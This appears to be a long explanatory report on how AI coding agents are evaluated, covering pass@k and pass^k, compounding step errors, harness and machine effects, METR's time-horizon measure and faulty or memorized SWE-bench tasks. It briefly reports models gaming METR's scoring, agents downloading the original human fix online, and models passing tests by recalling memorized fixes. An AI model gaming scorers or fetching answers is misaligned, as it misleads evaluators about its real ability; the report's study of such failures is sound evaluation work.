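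*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded how agents reached a passing result. The researchers merged several successful runs of each SWE-bench task into a map of known good routes and compared other runs with it. They classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as lucky passes, with signs such as repeated blind attempts or no check of the final code. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% between models, and some models shifted by as many as five places when ranked by this quality score instead of pass rate. The 10.7% depends on a cutoff the researchers chose, and an original solution could lose points for differing from earlier ones.

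Step grading is also hard to automate. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best one succeeded in only 26.8% of the software engineering runs. Hidden tests take far less effort and produce the same result no matter who runs them, which helps explain why companies report final outcomes instead of step grades.

### Several attempts: pass@k and pass^k

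Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often repeat each task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, two formulas estimate what would happen in k attempts, where k is at most n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed.

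If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, its reported success rate could be about 99%, 70% or about 29%, depending on the formula and k. With k = 1, both formulas give 70%. With k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Only one of these groups consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 99%. The seven successes can form C(7, 3) = 35 groups of three, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%.

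Cubing 0.7 gives 34% instead of 29%. That would be right if the agent's true success rate were exactly 70%, but seven out of ten is only an estimate, and cubing an estimate gives too high an answer on average. The formulas avoid this error by counting groups of actual attempts.

A benchmark averages these figures over all its tasks, and two agents with the same average pass@1 can differ in reliability. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50%. If another has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

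Real coding agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on the small open model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass^5 would have been only 0.5%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. An agent based on the larger Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

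The right measure depends on how a failed attempt affects the user. Pass@k scores assume that the best attempt is always chosen, so pass@5 is relevant if a developer can run five attempts and reliably recognise a good one. Otherwise, the developer has five candidate changes and doesn't know which to keep. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to choose among an agent's attempts on SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task. Using the model's choices raised the success rate from 75.6% for a random attempt to 78.0%.

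For work that nobody checks, pass^k is more informative. In an early example, Anthropic's October 2024 addendum reported pass^k for up to eight attempts on tau-bench, which simulates customer service conversations in which the agent must follow a shop's or an airline's policies. Consistency matters here because an agent that gives one customer the right refund and refuses the next customer with the same claim isn't much use to the shop. On a single attempt, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 69.2% of the retail cases and 46.0% of the airline cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku beat Claude 3 Opus on retail cases by 51.0% to 45.1%, and its score also fell more slowly as the number of required successes rose. The addendum gave only pass@1 for SWE-bench Verified, so readers could not tell how consistently the models fixed the same bug.

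### When every step has to succeed

A simple model shows why long tasks might be hard. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of success is p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

By the same formula, small improvements in accuracy per step are valuable. At 99.9% per step, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, and its chance falls to about one half only after 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly. The paper listed three assumptions, none of which holds for real agents: step accuracy is constant, errors are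 independent and the model never corrects itself.

#### Error correction

Programmers fix most of their mistakes when a program crashes or a test fails, and agents can do the same. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software engineering agents missed their first mistake 76% of the time when reasoning on their own, but they still solved 72% of those tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the fault. Agents operating computers detected their mistakes more often but recovered only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them less useful feedback.

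An agent that can repair its own errors completes many more long tasks. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs 70% of those errors before they matter, only 0.3% of steps cause the task to fail, and it completes a 100-step task 74% of the time instead of 37%. Whether a long run succeeds depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error or beyond repair.

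*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, a system that splits a task into single steps and corrects errors at each one. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), the system collects answers to a step until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. Suppose that each vote is independently right 99% of the time and that only one wrong answer is possible. Requiring a lead of four votes then produces a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, which gives a 99% chance of completing a million steps without error. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The method works only if the steps are small, the system can compare the answers, and the votes don't share the same mistake. Deciding how to restructure a program rarely meets those conditions.

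#### Errors that come in clusters

Errors are not independent either. In software engineering runs, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks produce many errors in the same run, but one mistake can also cause the next.

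For the same share of wrong steps, more runs can finish without an error when errors are clustered. If every step followed the software engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. At that rate, about 43% of 28-step runs would contain no error if errors were clustered, compared with 25% if they were independent, because clustering concentrates the errors in fewer runs. However, the runs that do go wrong are much worse, and a single error is harder to recover from.

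*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than a model with independent errors predicts, and attributed this to correlated errors. As the calculation above shows, correlation alone cannot explain the faster fall. The error rate must also rise during long runs, or agents must recover less often. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It predicts that runs will either go well or derail badly, for reasons that researchers cannot yet reliably anticipate.

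#### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to test whether accuracy stays constant over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on every turn the model had to look up a new word and add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct through turn 15 in less than half of its runs.

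To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in very large models, so earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. They could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 added over 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. Those models are now old, and adding numbers is much easier to specify than software work, but the experiment shows that the error rate can depend on a run's history and that training can change this.

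Newer reasoning models still don't have one fixed step accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on these steps. The longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to be the largest single cause. A step accuracy measured on a 50-step task may therefore be too high for a 100-step task, even on its first steps.

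The result also complicates the proposal in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Zhao showed that one cannot tell from success rates on separate short and long tasks how the risk changes within a task, because the long tasks may be harder from the start.

### Sampling error and repeated trials

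The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified comes from 500 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks, and the model attempted each one once, the standard error is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. This gives the 4.4-point margin mentioned earlier and an interval from 44.6% to 53.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

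Treating two models' scores as independent samples usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them, because both models attempt the same tasks. In 2024 the upgraded Sonnet led the previous best public score by 3.8 points. The standard error of that lead is 3.2 points if the scores are treated as independent. If the models had different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points, since the other tasks don't affect the difference. The lead would then be 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual significance threshold of about two. Readers need each model's result on every task to do this calculation.

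Running the same agent again also changes the score. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times with the same setup, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The scores still varied when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

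More trials reduce this run-to-run variation but, as on Terminal-Bench-Science, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model solves half of 500 tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Its score has a standard error of 2.24 points with one trial per task, 2.06 with five and 2.01 with an unlimited number, so five times as much computing reduces the error very little. Repeating trials helps more when the question concerns only these 500 tasks, for example whether a new set of instructions improves the score on them. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and five trials cut the standard error from 0.97 points to 0.44.

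Running more trials also does not correct a fault that all the trials share. If the hidden tests reject a correct solution or the machine has too little memory, the same error will recur in a hundred trials.

### How test conditions change a score

#### The harness

Most studies that compare harnesses run each one only once, so part of the difference they find may be ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the same harness again. They used seven models and three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

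On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning with the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

A single run can be misleading. On a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

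Some combinations of model and harness did differ by much more. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, apparently because it did not let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

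Other 2026 studies support a small average effect of the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) looked only at how agents differ in overall ability and attributed 81% of that variation to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to particular pairings of the two. The harness's share is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

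Larger effects reported in the literature need to be read with caution. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. One harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread came from how well the researchers had connected each harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved one model's tau-bench score by 27 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

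The harness affects cost more, and more consistently, than it affects success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates were within 8 points of each other, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. A buyer who sees only the success rates would miss most of the difference between the harnesses.

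#### Effort and step limits

The effect of reasoning effort can depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points with the other two harnesses. A change of 2 or 3 points is about one task, so only the fall suggests a real effect. For models with a high-effort setting, they used it in every harness, which kept effort from distorting the comparison.

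Step limits matter most when a task needs more steps than the limit allows. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 7 points on OSWorld with a higher limit, but this is only partly evidence for the effect, because Anthropic improved the prompt at the same time. Its score on office software rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, while its score on operating system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. The margin of error on the operating system score was about 20 points either way, so the fall may be chance. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on average, so the lowest limit would stop many runs early.

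#### Machines and network access

The programs an agent runs need memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only the machine's resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

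The difference had two causes. Under strict limits, the system stopped any program that even briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut those errors to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, since the agent would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory made new solutions possible. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages, which worked on a machine with ample memory but crashed a small one before the model had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematical code themselves and needed little memory.

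Five times the memory raised the SWE-bench score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless both developers have published matching configurations. By that standard, Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a buyer no reason to prefer either model.

Network access can have a much larger effect, because an agent may find the original human fix online. Cursor prevented this on SWE-bench Pro by restricting internet access and hiding the projects' later change history. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the fix in 71% of their attempts.

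Evaluators may also be unable to run some tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how it does on the missing 23.

#### Safeguards

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. R&D World attributes the gap to requests that Fable 5's safeguards redirected to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gap amounts to about three of them. The 88.0% score is a better estimate of the underlying model's ability, but a Fable 5 customer would get performance closer to 84.3%.

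Outside testers had to decide how to count these requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

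A third option is to leave out the affected tasks, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 22.0% of all tasks when Opus 4.8 helped with the rest.

### What a complete report of one score would state

Several of these researchers recommend better reporting. Bjarnason and colleagues want multiple runs per task, enough to detect the claimed improvement. Liu and Han ask for a repeated run beside every comparison of harnesses, and Vats and Golev ask for tokens per solved task. Anthropic wants benchmarks to specify the resources a task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops it. Their advice, combined with the other conditions above, would produce a report like this one for an invented model.

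| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified, none left out |
| Scoring rule | All hidden tests must pass; no partial credit |
| Attempts | 5 per task, with one submission per attempt |
| Score | pass@1 72.0%; pass^5 58% |
| Uncertainty | ±3.7 points for the choice of tasks; single runs ranged from 70.8% to 73.4% |
| Model | Exact version, at medium effort |
| Harness | Name and version, with full instructions and tools |
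| Limits | 250 steps, 60 minutes and 32,000 tokens per response |
| Machine | 4 processors; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, stopped at 24 GB |
| Network | No internet access; later project history removed |
| Safeguards | 1.2% of attempts refused and counted as failures; no other model used |
| Cost | $1.90 per solved task, including failed attempts |
| Individual results | Outcome of every attempt, with a record of its steps |

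A developer could put most of this in one paragraph and publish the individual results as a file. Other researchers could then calculate pass^k, compare two models on the same tasks, and check whether a passing run had copied the answer or deleted someone's data.

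## Measuring tasks by how long they take a person

Even if a developer reports every condition behind a score of 72%, readers may still not know how large the tasks were. METR's time horizon accounts for task size. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

### From human timings to a horizon

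METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon.

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 60 minutes long, because 40 × 60 × 90 = 60³. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

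The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve. If a task takes people t minutes, the model's chance of success p follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and t = 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

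OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The two lengths are 2.45 doublings apart, which gives β = 1.386 / 2.45 = 0.565 and α = 4.01. Readers can use β and α to calculate the model's chance of success at other task lengths.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
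|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 29 seconds or less. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

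In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes a person, not the agent, which usually finishes the tasks it solves several times faster. "Serial" excludes work that people could easily share out, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task.

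Even when a model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks overall, its chance of success varies from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas a statistical model that treated runs as independent predicted about 60%. A user who learns which two-hour tasks a model can handle may therefore get a success rate well above 50%.

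The horizon also does not apply to every kind of job. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are nearly all technical, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people nevertheless share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

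### The half-life reading

Ord proposes that the risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, h, and the chance of success on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h). This is the independent-step formula with minutes in place of steps.

The half-life formula does not fit GPT-5's published horizons. It predicts too much success on short tasks and too little on long ones. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks, but METR estimates its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. On eight-hour tasks, the formula predicts 9% success, while METR's curve predicts 26%.

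A constant risk of failure within each task could still produce METR's flatter curve if the risk differed from task to task. The model would fail some short tasks that were hard for it and solve some long ones that were easy for it, as GPT-5 did among the two-hour tasks. The half-life may therefore describe an agent's progress through one task fairly well, but it predicts success across a varied set of tasks poorly.

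### Estimates from 2025 to 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It combined two existing collections of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new shorter ones. The tasks took people from one second to 16 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. A later version of the paper, with the narrower title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

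By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March Cotra, who works at METR, called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or about three and a half doublings. Even at four months per doubling, that is more than a year of progress.

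The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models could already do all but relatively few of the tasks. The 50% point then depends on a handful of long tasks, whose human times are more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Time Horizon 1.1 has too few long tasks to rank the newest models.

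In November, METR extended its tests with open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that task length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Those figures agree with the 2025 starting point of 50 minutes. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes 5.6 doublings, which over the 20 months between the two reports is one doubling every 3.6 months.

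The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so task lengths are still partly guesswork. METR's September comparison of Claude Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1 relied mainly on a single task rather than on a time horizon.

### Whose time is the yardstick?

METR's testers have usually never seen the code before. A maintainer who knows where Django keeps its validators might fix the username bug in ten minutes, while a contractor new to Django might need an hour. METR would record an hour. It acknowledges that its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take in an everyday job, and advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The comparison is fair to the agent, which also starts without context, but an employer with experienced staff would save less time than the horizon suggests.

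METR also drops failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and pushes the estimate down. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took those failures into account and found horizons 28% to 47% higher. In the same reanalysis, a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people moved every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

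The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is twice as long too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change if the error varied with task length, for instance if METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule that out and asked METR for the data.

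Testers' motivation also affects horizon estimates. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, defines a model's horizon differently from METR, as the task length at which its success curve meets that of METR's human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the testers, so its horizon by this definition came out at 444 billion minutes. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would be 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition is less sensitive to such differences because it does not depend on where two nearly parallel curves cross, but the example shows how much estimates depend on a few people's results on the longest tasks.

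### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR chose tasks with complete instructions and clear criteria for success so that a program could score the results. Much paid work has neither. In the original study, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as surroundings that change while the agent works or mistakes that it cannot undo, to see whether this matters. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This gives some support for applying the trend, though not the horizon itself, to less tidy work, but the support is limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16. METR later found that agents' results also drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

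The November update tests judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of coding problems because a program can check the answers, but they have no such check for a good research idea. A model can therefore have a week-long horizon on checkable tasks and still do poorly on a much shorter task that needs judgement.

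*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that models have much shorter horizons on work inside AI companies than on METR's scale. Naam estimated that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's published data on its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

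These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from another index of AI ability rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and it lies in the range where METR considers its own suite unreliable. The companies' tasks may also include some that no model could have completed. But even dividing the factor of 133 by ten would leave a large gap, and nothing in METR's method rules one out.

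### The shape of the curve

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs fairly steadily outside that range. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply their horizon by ten.

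Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did. The correction changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and they did no better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve shape for all 26 models, so every model's results could help determine it.

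For current models, the uncertainty about long tasks matters more. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take people up to 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again at 50 hours, a small improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply, but if it starts to rise more steeply, horizons could stall even as the models keep improving.

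Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly to claims about the speed of progress, because no measure of AI capability has units that stay the same size across the scale, as degrees Celsius do. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the growth in horizons better than a linear or hyperbolic one, but horizons are measured in minutes of human time. No trend line fitted to those minutes can show that each doubling adds as much ability as the last.

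### What a horizon adds to a percentage

On METR's curve, GPT-5 would score 66% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks and 26% on one of eight-hour tasks, a gap that readers could mistake for a difference between models. The horizon separates the model's ability from the benchmark's mix of task lengths, and it gives a manager with a one-hour job a more relevant starting estimate than an average over tasks of unknown length.

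Measuring by time horizon also allows comparisons over a longer period. A model that scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified has only 5 points left to gain, but evaluators can add longer tasks to a time horizon suite and keep the same unit. However, METR also ran short of hard tasks, and a task that takes a person a week is expensive to time even once.

An ordinary percentage score is often better than a time horizon for choosing between two current models. The interval around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was too wide to distinguish it from a model with half or twice that horizon, while a few hundred tasks resembling the buyer's own work could reveal a difference of several percentage points. The horizon is most useful for tracking progress over years, because most corrections to the human timings change the individual estimates but have little effect on the doubling time.

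Both measures depend equally on the program that scores each attempt. If the scorer accepts a faulty solution to a task that takes a person four hours, METR's curve counts the attempt as a success.

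## When passing the tests does not mean solving the task

Contributors wrote each of SWE-bench's hidden tests to check one particular change. They already had the finished code and had no reason to allow for other solutions, so their tests can reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones.

### Four kinds of faulty task

Some tests require a detail that the task description doesn't include. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the task pylint-4551, a user wants the diagrams to show the types that programmers write beside their variables. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. If a model's code produces correct diagrams but uses another name for the function, the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

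Other tests check behaviour that the task description leaves out. In sympy-18199, a task from the algebra library SymPy, a user reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic sometimes missed the root zero. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others in the same function, but the task description covers only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

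Tests can also be too weak to catch a wrong fix. In django-10973, the model has to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human fix first converts the password to text. The original test uses only a password that is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 submissions that left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

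Finally, the instructions can be misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue Open Library. The instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

Weak tests raise scores, and the other faults lower them. The errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test while a more capable model that hasn't memorized the fix fails.

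### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

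The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had tests that required details the task did not state, 26 had tests for behaviour the task did not ask for, and 7 had other problems. OpenAI judged that these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3. That choice also biased the audit towards tests that reject correct solutions. A task with weak tests is easy to pass, so it would rarely have been among the 138 audited. The audit therefore gives little indication of how many passing submissions are wrong.

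### What the models remembered

OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the tasks during training. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw details of the task out of another model (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview). A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second check screened for cases in which GPT-5 had itself revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

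All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a Django issue about logging in, named the right class and method and wrote the new condition exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099, which belongs to the username bug, and returned the whole fix with the correct line numbers, along with details of the description.

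OpenAI published examples but no count, so readers cannot tell how many of the 500 tasks each model has memorized. A model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may also be able to solve the task without having memorized it. For example, a competent programmer could work out the username fix in minutes.

Stronger evidence comes from django-14725, where the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and wrote its solution to match. The pattern extended beyond this task, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

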